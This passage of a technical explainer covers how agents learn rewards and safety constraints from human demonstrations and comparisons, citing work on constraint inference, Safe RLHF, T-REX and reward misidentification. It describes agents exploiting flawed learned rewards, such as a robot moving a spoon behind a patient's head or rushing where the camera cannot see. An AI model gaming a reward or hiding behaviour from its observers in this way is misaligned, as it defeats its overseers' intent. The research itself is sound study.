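$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d,$$

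where *c* is the cost of a step and *d* is the limit. If costs are never negative and *d* is 0, every step with a cost is off limits. If *d* is higher, the agent has a budget, which it must keep to on average but can exceed on a particular trip.

### What an untaken shortcut shows

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an expert who reaches a goal by the longer of two bridges. A lion is on the shorter one, but the learner's simulator has no lion. If the learner knows that the expert wants to arrive quickly, it can infer some reason to avoid the shorter bridge.

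Good demonstrations never violate a limit, so a learner can infer one only from higher-reward options that the person passed up. The person may have passed up such an option because it was forbidden, because it was unattractive for a reason that the learner's reward leaves out, or because they didn't notice it. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Methods therefore generally assume that the learner knows the reward, and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour the reward does not.

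Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, generate trajectories that score better than the demonstration and treat all of them as unsafe. Usually many different constraints would rule these trajectories out. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the possible constraints using the maximum-entropy model. For a set of constraints *C* that every demonstration obeys, the probability of the demonstrations is

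$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N\mid C)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{Z(C)},$$

where *Z*(*C*) sums only over the trajectories that *C* permits. The reward is fixed, so the best constraint is the one that makes *Z*(*C*) smallest, which means removing the most probable trajectories that nobody took.

Suppose the coffee robot knows that the person wants a short route, with β = 1, and sees them take route B. With nothing forbidden, the model gives B a probability of 12%. A ban on near steps removes route A and raises this to 95%, while a ban on route C hardly changes it. After ten trips by B, the ban on near steps makes the data about a billion times as probable as no ban. But someone who had never noticed the way past the laptop would make the same ten trips. Someone with *k* = 3 takes B on 94% of trips, so they would also make the same ten trips more often than not. The robot is confident in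 the ban only because it assumes that the reward depends on length alone.

Under this formula, forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated gives the best fit. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, on a single state, action or feature, and stop when the next one barely improves the fit. They tested this on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The program found most of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so that move would have been rare even without the ban.

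They also learned a reward from people crossing an empty floor, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the same floor. The program detected the obstacle but also marked three squares that weren't part of it. With a looser stopping rule, it would have found more of the obstacle but probably added more false constraints. The method requires every demonstration to obey the constraints, so if even one person cuts across a corner that is off limits, the program won't learn that constraint.

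Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of candidate constraints with a neural network that classifies each action in each state as allowed or forbidden, so their method works with continuous movement and doesn't need to know in advance where actions lead. They learned a forbidden region from a simulated four-legged robot and applied it to two other robots, one of which had two disabled legs. Both performed as well as experts. However, a low violation count is weak evidence that a learner has found the right limit. Two simpler methods also produced no violations, but they forbade so much that their robots got less reward than robots that ignored the constraints.

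### Limits without a known reward

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that when the learner doesn't know the reward, ordinary IRL with a penalty in place of the limit can fail. Suppose someone wants short trips but must average no more than one near step per trip. Their best policy is to take A half the time and B half the time. The only penalty that makes both routes optimal is *k* = 1, and with that penalty a robot that always takes A does equally well but takes twice the permitted number of near steps.

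Suppose a second person has the same limit but minds each metre twice as much. They also alternate between A and B, but the penalty that fits their behaviour is 2. No single penalty explains both people's behaviour, although a single limit does.

Lindner and colleagues learn the limit from people who share it but have different, unknown rewards. Their method relies on the fact that a mixture of safe policies is also safe, because its average cost lies between theirs. If $f(\pi)$ is the list of average feature totals under a policy and $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ are the demonstrators' policies, the agent may use any policy for which

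$$f(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i f(\pi_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,\quad\sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

Suppose one person always takes B and another always takes route D, which is 5 m long with one near step. The robot can then mix the two in any proportion. It must not take A, which has more near steps than anyone has shown to be acceptable, or C, because there might be a limit on length. Lindner and colleagues prove that this is the largest set of policies that the demonstrations can guarantee to be safe, assuming that every demonstration is safe and each cost is a weighted sum of known features.

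The guarantee makes the agent very cautious when it has few demonstrations. In a driving simulation, the agent learned from left and right turns at a junction and then had to drive straight on. It stayed safe, but needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When the set of permitted policies was small, the agent sometimes failed to find one and stopped before the junction. The IRL methods drove reasonably well and mostly avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and followed other cars too closely.

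### A price or a ban

A single overall pick between two routes combines reward and cost. If the person picks B over A, they may give near steps a high penalty, or they may regard near steps as forbidden and otherwise want the shortest route. Or they may allow at most one near step per trip, a limit that A exceeds.

The robot can separate these explanations by offering a longer detour. Route F is 14 m long and stays clear of the laptop. With *k* = 3, F scores −14 and A scores −10, so someone who penalizes steps near the laptop but has no limit should now choose A. The table assumes that β = 1 and that people with a limit never choose a route that breaks it over one that doesn't.

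| Pick | Price of *k* = 3 | Ban on near steps | At most one near step |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| F over A | 1.8% | 100% | 100% |
| B over D | 88.1% | 100% | 26.9% |

The question about F and A separates the cost from the two limits, and the question about B and D helps separate the limits from each other. Route C wouldn't have worked in place of F, because at 9 m it is still slightly better than A for someone with *k* = 3.

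A demonstrator in this room would never reveal the difference, because nobody drives 14 m when a clear 6 m route is available. Selections have an advantage here because the robot can still put F on a menu.

However, if *k* could be any number, picking F over A shows only that *k* is above 5. In general, picking a clear route of *L* metres over A shows only that *k* is above (*L* − 4)/2. Picking a finite detour therefore can't prove that there is an absolute ban, though a single reliable pick of A would rule one out.

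The distinction may not matter if the penalty is large enough. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) considers trajectories of *L* steps in which the person's other rewards never exceed *m* in size at any step. The worst safe trajectory scores at least −*Lm*, and the best unsafe one scores at most *Lm* minus the penalty, so any penalty above 2*Lm* makes every safe trajectory better than every unsafe one. If the coffee robot's trips have at most 20 steps of a metre each, this bound is 40, though a penalty of 20 would be enough because distance never earns points. But a penalty of 25 that works like a ban in a flat may not work like one in a hospital with long corridors.

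### Asking about help and harm separately

A learner can ask about the cost directly instead of inferring it from overall picks. The best-known example is Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used to train Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer may win on helpfulness while a refusal wins on harmlessness.

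The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons train a cost model, but comparisons alone can't say where the limit is, because adding the same constant to every cost leaves all of them unchanged. The safe and unsafe labels fix the constant. Dai and colleagues treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of 0. The loss is

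$$-\sum\log\sigma\big(C(y_{\text{more harmful}})-C(y_{\text{less harmful}})\big)-\sum\log\sigma\big(s\,C(y)\big),$$

where *C* is the cost model, *y* is an answer, and *s* is +1 if the annotator marked the answer unsafe and −1 if they marked it safe.

The program then trains the language model to maximise average reward minus λ times average cost. It raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Like the coffee robot's *k*, λ is the weight given to cost relative to reward, but the program finds it by adjusting to the limit, so no annotator has to say how much help would justify a given harm. In the example with two people who alternate between A and B, the same limit would produce a λ of 1 for one person and 2 for the other.

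Dai and colleagues report that three rounds of this training made the model both more helpful and less harmful, according to human evaluators. They wanted every answer to have a cost below 0, but this was too hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though one answer is clearly harmful. A stricter limit reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

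*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to stay within its limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents two algorithms that skip the reward model and proves that they converge to the best policy within the limit.

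### Finding the unsafe step

Whole trajectories are easy to label, but an agent needs to know which steps to avoid. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, assume that the learner knows the reward and the limit, and that each step has a cost of either 0 or 1. An evaluator marks a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. The natural model calculates the probability that a segment is safe by multiplying the probabilities for its steps, but in long segments this product can become so small that training is unstable. For example, if every step is 90% likely to be safe, a segment of 100 steps has a 0.003% chance of being safe.

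They instead give every step the label of its segment and train a classifier on the steps. An unsafe step always gets the right label, but a safe step can get either label, and the classifier counts it as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. On route A, for example, the last clear step before the laptop appears only on trips that pass the laptop, so the coffee robot would learn to avoid that step too.

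The errors are all on the side of caution. Chirra and colleagues prove that if the labels are correct and cover every state, a policy that stays within the limit under the learned cost also stays within it under the true cost. Shorter segments reduce the excess caution but require more labels. *TraCeS* (2025) addresses the same problem of finding the responsible steps when the learner has only a few labels for whole trajectories.

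### The right order with the wrong average

Comparisons can show more than labels about which violations are worse, but they may not show how much worse. Suppose the one harmful answer in the earlier example really has a cost of 20. The average cost is then 1.1, which breaks the limit. A cost model that gives that answer 8 still ranks all ten answers correctly and puts each on the right side of the boundary, but its average is −0.1, so the limit appears to be met.

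Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that this is a common problem because real costs often have a long tail. A robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble, so a few trips have very high costs. The standard Bradley-Terry loss tends to produce a more symmetrical spread of costs and underestimates the average. In principle, how often people make mistakes could reveal how far apart the trips' costs are, but Li and colleagues assume that people make no mistakes, so the choices reveal only the order of the costs.

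To fix this, they push the cost of every unsafe trajectory above a positive number δ instead of just above 0. They call the gap a dead zone. The table gives the true cost followed by the reward earned in three simulated navigation tasks. Agents should earn as much reward as they can without exceeding the limit.

| Task | Limit | Agent given the true cost | Safe RLHF's cost model | Li and colleagues' cost model | Chirra and colleagues' method |
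|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 / 23.5 | 27.0 / 24.3 | 18.5 / 23.4 | 8.2 / 5.8 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 / 4.8 | 41.9 / 4.1 | 34.9 / 3.2 | 20.1 / 1.1 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 / 9.0 | 50.8 / 9.0 | 37.5 / 8.7 | 4.3 / −2.0 |

Safe RLHF's cost model led to violations in all three tasks, while Chirra and colleagues' method was so cautious that the robots achieved little. In their own tests, Chirra and colleagues had found performance close to that of an agent given the true cost, so the result probably depends a good deal on the task and segment length.

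The dead zone worked well here, but it is partly a guess about how bad the unsafe trips are. With δ = 0 the method reduces to the standard loss, and with δ = 2 the robot became too cautious. The program adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe trips matches the labelled share, but that share doesn't measure how far over the limit those trips went. Asking people about severity would supply some of that information. *Safe RLHF-V*, which extends Safe RLHF to models that handle more than text, uses labels for minor, moderate and severe harm.

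### When the trade-off is unknown

Often the only data are overall picks, and the learner doesn't know how each person weighed safety against everything else. Letting people answer that two options are incomparable only partly solves this, because in the model that Drago and colleagues propose, the strength of the conflict between two objectives remains unknown. So the learned "safety" objective could be three quarters safety and one quarter speed. A limit on that quantity wouldn't be a limit on risk, because the robot could offset extra near steps by going faster. If the learner doesn't overestimate the conflict, a policy that is best for some weighting of the two learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones, so the robot makes a sensible trade-off, though perhaps not the one the person wanted.

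Lin and Brown try to learn the limit from what different people's preferences have in common. They assume that each person's reward is the sum of a personal goal and a large penalty for unsafe steps that everyone shares. With unlimited picks and a large enough penalty, a single reward model fitted to everyone's picks ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. But the model also learns the majority's personal goals. If most people wanted the robot to go to the kitchen, adding the learned reward to a new task in the bedroom would also reward the robot for going to the kitchen.

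Their alternative is to learn a set of skills from the picks, each matching the behaviour that some part of the crowd prefers. When the agent pursues a new task, it can choose only among those skills. If all the skills are safe, switching between them should be safe too. The results below are averages over six simulated environments. Safety cost is scaled so that an agent that ignores safety scores 1, and task reward is scaled so that an agent given the true safety cost scores 1.

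| What the agent used | Safety cost | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| Task reward and a reward learned from overall picks, weighted equally | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Skills learned from overall picks | 0.02–0.03 | 0.92–0.93 |
| Task reward and a reward learned from picks about safety alone | 0.01 | 1.04 |

Separate questions about safety gave the best balance, so they are still worth asking where possible. Without them, the skills did better than the combined reward, whose results also depended heavily on the weight given to the learned part. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the combined reward's normalised scores, averaged over the weights tried, fell by at least 0.1, while the skills' scores fell by less than 0.02.

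The approach can't distinguish a shared limit from a shared taste. If everyone in the crowd likes slow, quiet robots, the skills will all be slow and quiet, whether or not speed is dangerous. The approach also relies on people agreeing about safety and answering accurately. A program generated the choices in these experiments. When Lin and Brown reversed some of them at random, the agents did their tasks about as well as before but violated the safety limits more often.

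## How agents trained on the learned reward behave

An agent trained on a learned reward can outperform the person who taught it. It can also behave terribly, even when the reward correctly predicts nearly all of the person's choices.

### Tasks the teacher can't perform

Selections let people teach behaviour that they can recognise but not produce. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated backflip, 800 to teach a cheetah-like robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an agent to stay level with the other cars in the racing game Enduro. No score exists for these behaviours, so the researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching.

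"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also measures performance on tasks that have a true reward, which is hidden from the agents. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents nearly matched those that received the true reward after about 700 comparisons per task. Human answers ranged from half as useful to just as useful as error-free answers from a program. With 1,400 of the program's answers, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave points earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to success.

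In the game Enduro, an agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, so it can learn little from the game's score. People tended to pick clips in which the agent was making progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices outscored one trained on the game's score.

Results on the other Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In Q\*bert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. Each result with human comparisons comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

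### Learning from poor demonstrations

People can also rank demonstrations that are all bad. Suppose someone with *k* = 3 demonstrates only routes A and C, and ranks C above A. A robot that copied this person could do no better than C, which scores −9. But the ranking implies that *k* is above 2.5, so a robot that learns from the ranking will take route B, which scores −6.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea. It starts with recordings ranked from worst to best and takes short excerpts from pairs of them. It then fits a neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, assuming that the excerpt from the higher-ranked recording is better. That assumption is often wrong for a particular pair of excerpts, but it allows a dozen recordings to yield thousands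 of training pairs. An agent then trains on the learned reward.

The table compares T-REX with the best of the 12 recordings it learned from and with the better of two imitation methods that don't use the ranking.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Better imitation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
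| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, but the conditions were favourable. The demonstrations came from a program at successive stages of learning each game and were ranked by their true scores. The imitation methods had less information, and one of them does badly on Atari games even with expert demonstrations. The T-REX scores are also the best of three training runs.

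With recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games. It scored 20,000 in Video Pinball against the best player's 4,210, but 0 in Montezuma's Revenge against 2,600. In another test, crowd workers ranked the program's recordings. They got 59% to 88% of the pairs right, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. Brown and colleagues didn't combine human play with human rankings, which is what a real user would provide.

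The Q\*bert score shows how unpredictable extrapolation can be. The agent learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which never happened in the recordings. The learned reward matched the true score poorly in that game, so the agent was probably lucky that this trick earned real points. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games that neither side won clearly.

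Brown, Goo and Niekum later proved a condition under which an agent is certain to beat its demonstrations, which the blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* explains step by step. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1, the condition is

$$J^*-J_{\text{demo}}>\varepsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\varepsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible return. On the right, $\varepsilon_\Phi$ is the largest gap between the agent's feature totals and those of the best policy, and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the learned reward's largest error in any state. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 in a single state makes the last term 20 points. The guarantee therefore helps most when the demonstrations are very poor, and is of little use for showing that an agent can beat an expert.

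The same researchers' follow-up method, D-REX, generates rankings automatically. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to it, and ranks the noisier behaviour as worse. If noisier behaviour is in fact worse, demonstrations alone can provide some of the benefit of comparisons.

### Better answers than people wrote

The best-known evidence for learning from comparisons in language models comes from two OpenAI experiments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues first trained models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then hired people to compare summaries, fitted a reward model to about 65,000 comparisons, and trained the language models further on that reward.

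Judges preferred the summaries of a comparison-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had trained only on the written summaries, the figure was 43%. The comparison-trained models wrote longer summaries, which accounts for about a third of the advantage at 6.7 billion parameters. After an adjustment for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries were still preferred to the human ones about 65% of the time.

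Stiennon and colleagues suggest that imitation falls short because a model trained to reproduce written examples gets no signal that inventing a fact is worse than choosing a different synonym, and because it learns to reproduce the bad examples along with the good ones. A comparison between two summaries can penalise an invented fact directly.

However, the demonstrations were summaries Reddit users had already written, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of work by people whom the researchers had trained and monitored. A fair test would have had the same people spend the same time writing summaries, but the researchers considered that too expensive. The models trained on comparisons had also learned from all the demonstrations first. The experiment shows that adding comparisons to ordinary demonstrations can help a great deal, but it doesn't show that comparing summaries is a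 better use of people's time than writing them.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a fair test with InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3. The same team of about 40 contractors wrote many of the demonstrations and ranked the models' answers. In 73% of comparisons, judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model of the same size that had learned only from demonstrations.

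The amounts of data still differed, with demonstrations covering about 13,000 prompts and rankings covering 33,000. Each ranking of four to nine answers gives between 6 and 36 comparisons. InstructGPT also started from a demonstration-trained model and was then trained on another 31,000 prompts, so the result combines the effects of different data, more data and more training. The advantage didn't depend on pleasing particular contractors, however, since people who had provided none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had.

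These results seem to conflict with the test of DITTO, in which four demonstrations did better than 500 comparisons. But the model in that test never produced the right style by itself, while InstructGPT had already been trained on demonstrations and could write good answers for the contractors to pick.

### Accurate rewards and bad behaviour

A learned reward is reliable only for behaviour similar to what the person compared, but training pushes the agent towards any behaviour that the learned reward scores highly, including behaviour unlike what was compared. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how severe this problem can be. They fitted reward models to 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks, tested the models on new comparisons of the same kind, and then trained agents on the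 learned rewards.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The problem is causal confusion, in which the reward model relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. In nearly all the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction almost always brought it closer. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The agent then moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind their head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with success, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin.

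These agents scored higher under the learned rewards than agents that did the tasks properly, so poor training of the agent doesn't explain their behavior. In the reaching task, the spinning arm scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4.

More training comparisons helped the feeding agent, which succeeded 6% of the time with 780 comparisons, 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set, but the scratching agent hardly improved. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles, also usually helped. It didn't help in feeding, where the model had misused a relevant input, the position of the spoon.

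A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual check, poorly predicted how badly agents trained on it would behave. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. A larger network matched the true reward more closely than a smaller one on the behaviour in the comparisons, but less closely on the behaviour that agents learned in training.

A program made all the comparisons between recordings of an expert agent with different amounts of random movement added. People would compare more varied behaviour but would also make mistakes, and Tien and colleagues found that mistakes made the problem worse. The reward for a running cheetah was much easier to learn because it depended mostly on forward speed.

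Agents can rely on the wrong cues even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end during training. Agents correctly rewarded for reaching the coin can learn to run to the right instead of toward the coin. Agents that copy demonstrations can also rely on the wrong cues, and giving them more information sometimes makes them behave worse.

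### Over-optimisation and the distance penalty

Training can improve behaviour for a while and then damage it, even though the learned score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation. The standard defence is to penalise the agent for moving away from a reference policy, usually one that copies demonstrations. If $\pi_0$ is the reference policy, the agent maximises the average of

$$r(\tau)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)},$$

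where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The best policy then takes each route with probability proportional to $\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}$.

Suppose the coffee robot's reference policy takes route A on 49% of trips, B on 50%, and a new route G on 1%. Route G crosses the laptop's power cable and should score −20. Nobody has compared it with any other route, and the reward model gives it −1. The model scores A (−10) and B (−6) correctly.

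| Strength of the penalty, λ | Trips by route G | Average learned score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | 1% | −7.9 | −8.1 |
| 10 | 2% | −7.5 | −7.8 |
| 5 | 4% | −7.0 | −7.7 |
| 2 | 18% | −5.5 | −8.9 |
| 1 | 74% | −2.3 | −16.4 |

Weakening the penalty helps at first, because the robot replaces trips by route A with trips by route B. Weakening it further does harm, because the error about route G leads the robot to take G. The penalty discourages both changes, so a setting that keeps the robot from switching to G also keeps it taking A on 29% of trips.

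Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. They trained summarising models against one reward model with penalties of different strengths and asked people to judge the results. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The learned reward was still a better target than ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. When models were trained to maximise ROUGE, quality stopped improving sooner and at a lower level.

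Some of the reward model's flaws were easy to find. On posts in which people told embarrassing stories, the smaller model usually preferred a human-written summary when "What should I do?" was added to the end. It may have learned this preference because many other Reddit posts do ask for advice.

Distance from the reference policy is also only a rough guide to how much quality has suffered. One alternative to training a policy with reinforcement learning is to generate many summaries and keep the one with the highest learned reward. Stiennon and colleagues found that the two methods produced summaries of similar quality at the same average learned reward, although reinforcement learning had moved much further from the reference.

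Tien and colleagues found that a distance penalty made their robots behave worse. They had no reference policy whose probabilities they could calculate, so they trained a second network to estimate how unusual the agent's behaviour was. The agent could then exploit that network's errors as well as the reward model's. A language model that starts from a demonstration-trained copy avoids this problem, because both the model and the copy give exact probabilities for every answer.

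Someone has to choose λ, whatever the task. The learned score can't be used to choose it, because the score is highest when the penalty is weakest. Finding the best row of the coffee robot's table would require asking people about the new behaviour.

### Comparing the agent's latest behaviour

Asking people about new behaviour throughout training is also a remedy. If the coffee robot starts taking route G, recordings of G soon appear in the questions people are asked, and their answers lower G's score.

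In one test, Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward only to comparisons from the beginning of training. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless repetitive volleys. A program supplied error-free answers, so human mistakes weren't the cause. The early comparisons came from agents that played very differently from the later ones, and they captured only part of the true reward.

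This remedy requires people to stay available during training. Christiano and colleagues asked people questions less often as training went on, and OpenAI's language projects collected comparisons in batches. Stiennon and colleagues' final dataset included more than 8,000 comparisons in which both summaries came from a policy already trained on a learned reward. They didn't measure how much those comparisons helped.

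The agent's behaviour must also be varied enough for people's answers to be useful. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that if the agent explores poorly, the clips are too similar for people to convey much. Physical robots pose a further problem, because people can mark down a dangerous action only after the robot has performed it, at least in simulation.

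The success of Sign-SZPO, which collects new comparisons involving the current policy at every update, is encouraging. But the method differs from the standard one in too many other ways to attribute its success to the new comparisons alone.

### Outcomes the person can't see

New comparisons don't correct the learned reward if the recordings leave out something that matters. Suppose a camera shows the room with the laptop but not the hallway. A robot that rushes through the hallway spills coffee on the floor, but the person sees only that it arrived sooner and picks that recording. The learned reward then favors speed, and the robot learns to rush where the camera can't see it. More comparisons reinforce the error because the new recordings also leave out the hallway.

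The standard versions of the robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used penalise strong joint forces. People watching a clip can't see those forces, so the researchers removed the penalty. This made the test fair, but comparisons of such clips couldn't have taught a robot to limit the forces in its joints.

Later consequences are just as hard to see. Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors whether each answer was potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer, and instead asked about more specific features, such as violent content.

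Demonstrations have an advantage here because nobody has to judge a recording of the result. Someone carrying coffee slows down in the hallway whether or not a camera is there, because they can see the cup and would have to clean up a spill. To learn from this, the robot still needs a record of how they moved there.

The reward model can also lack information it needs. In one version of Tien and colleagues' feeding task, the agent succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model received all the relevant information, but only 4% when it received none about the food. In the second case, the agent brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward with the same limited information succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information was needed only to learn the reward, not to do the task.

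A learner that can't observe the full state may be able to estimate the hidden part from a learned model of the environment. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse such a learner and prove an upper bound on the error in its learned reward, provided that the hidden state doesn't depend too strongly on its own past. More comparisons from people reduce one part of this bound, but not the part that depends on the accuracy of the environment model.

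### Rewards learned from successes

Demonstrations leave gaps too, because people usually show a task going well. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that reward models for robots need far more examples of bad behaviour. Public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, partly because failures are costly or dangerous to collect and partly because researchers filter them out.

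ReWiND, one of the three reward models they tested, is trained only on successful videos and altered copies of them. The target score for each frame of a successful video is the fraction of the video that has elapsed, so a frame halfway through should score 0.5. The altered copies serve as artificial failures, with a target of 0. But shuffling or perturbing a successful video doesn't produce the mistakes that real robots make.

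The second model, GVL, prompts a general-purpose model (here GPT-5, released in 2025) to score the frames. The third, Dopamine, is a general-purpose model trained further on estimates of task progress. Tian and colleagues compared all three with human judgements of real robots. For pick-and-place tasks, the models ranked 72–77% of pairs in the same order as people did. For tool use, agreement was 52–62%, and guessing would give 50%.

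The three models typically erred by giving high scores to behaviour that made visible progress but was careless. In one video, a robot lifts a lid and puts it on the table as instructed, but knocks the lid into a bowl that it was supposed to avoid. All three models gave the video high scores.

The researchers then gave GVL examples of failures in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, but not on the hardest ones. Adding a score for each moment of a failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. GVL generated these scores itself, producing ten sets for each pair of attempts, and the researchers kept a set whose totals agreed with a person's preference between the two attempts.

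The failure examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so the improvement might be smaller on a new task. The experiment also measured only how well the models ranked recordings, and Tien and colleagues found that agents can behave badly even when a reward model ranks 98% of pairs correctly.

Tian and colleagues argue for collecting examples of failures even though general-purpose models have already been trained on many accidents from the internet, because few of those show robots or come with human judgements of how bad they were. They also doubt that measuring the reward model's uncertainty could replace collecting failures, because it is extremely hard to estimate from successful examples alone how often the model would reward a failure.

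Some demonstration-based methods do learn from bad examples. Maximum-entropy IRL compares the demonstrations with the behaviour it predicts, so if it predicts more knocks against the bowl than the demonstrations contain, it learns to penalise knocks without anyone having to judge them. But it treats every departure from the demonstrations as a mistake, including improvements that a person comparing recordings would have preferred.

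## Using demonstrations and selections together

A robot that has learned from demonstrations can ask the person about improvements it has found since. Demonstrations can also help a robot that learns by asking questions work out which ones are worth asking. Both ideas are sensible, but there is surprisingly little evidence that combining demonstrations and selections works better than using the better of the two alone, for the same effort from the person.

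### From a first guess to better questions

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref (short for "demonstrations and preferences"), a method for teaching robots. The later version, in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, has three steps.

1. The person gives one or more demonstrations.
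2. The robot turns them into a starting belief about the weights in the reward.
3. It asks questions chosen for their expected information, updating the belief after each answer, until no question is worth its cost.

The starting belief in the weights θ is

$$b_0(\theta)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,\exp\Big(\beta_D\,\theta\cdot\sum_i f(\tau_i)\Big),$$

where $f(\tau_i)$ is the list of feature totals in demonstration *i*, $\beta_D$ is the assumed reliability of the demonstrations, and $P(\theta)$ is the belief before any data, which the researchers spread evenly over all weights up to a fixed size.

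This is the maximum-entropy likelihood without its denominator. Dropping the denominator saves the robot from summing over trajectories, but the robot then looks only at what the person did and ignores what they passed up. With this formula, the coffee robot would learn nothing about *k* from a demonstration of route B, because B scores −6 whatever *k* is. The researchers also gave demonstrations very little weight, usually setting $\beta_D$ to 0.02, while the corresponding number for picks was 1. A demonstration therefore shifts the robot's belief only slightly, and the robot learns mostly from the questions.

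The 2019 version also uses the demonstration in its questions, where the person ranks it alongside two new trajectories. If they like a new one best, it replaces the demonstration in the next question. Palan and colleagues added this because, when a robot has many joints, the search for a good question often ends with two useless trajectories. Including the demonstration means that at least one option resembles what the person wants. Something similar could have helped in the test of DITTO, where the language model's two answers were usually wrong in the same way.

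### Why the demonstration comes first

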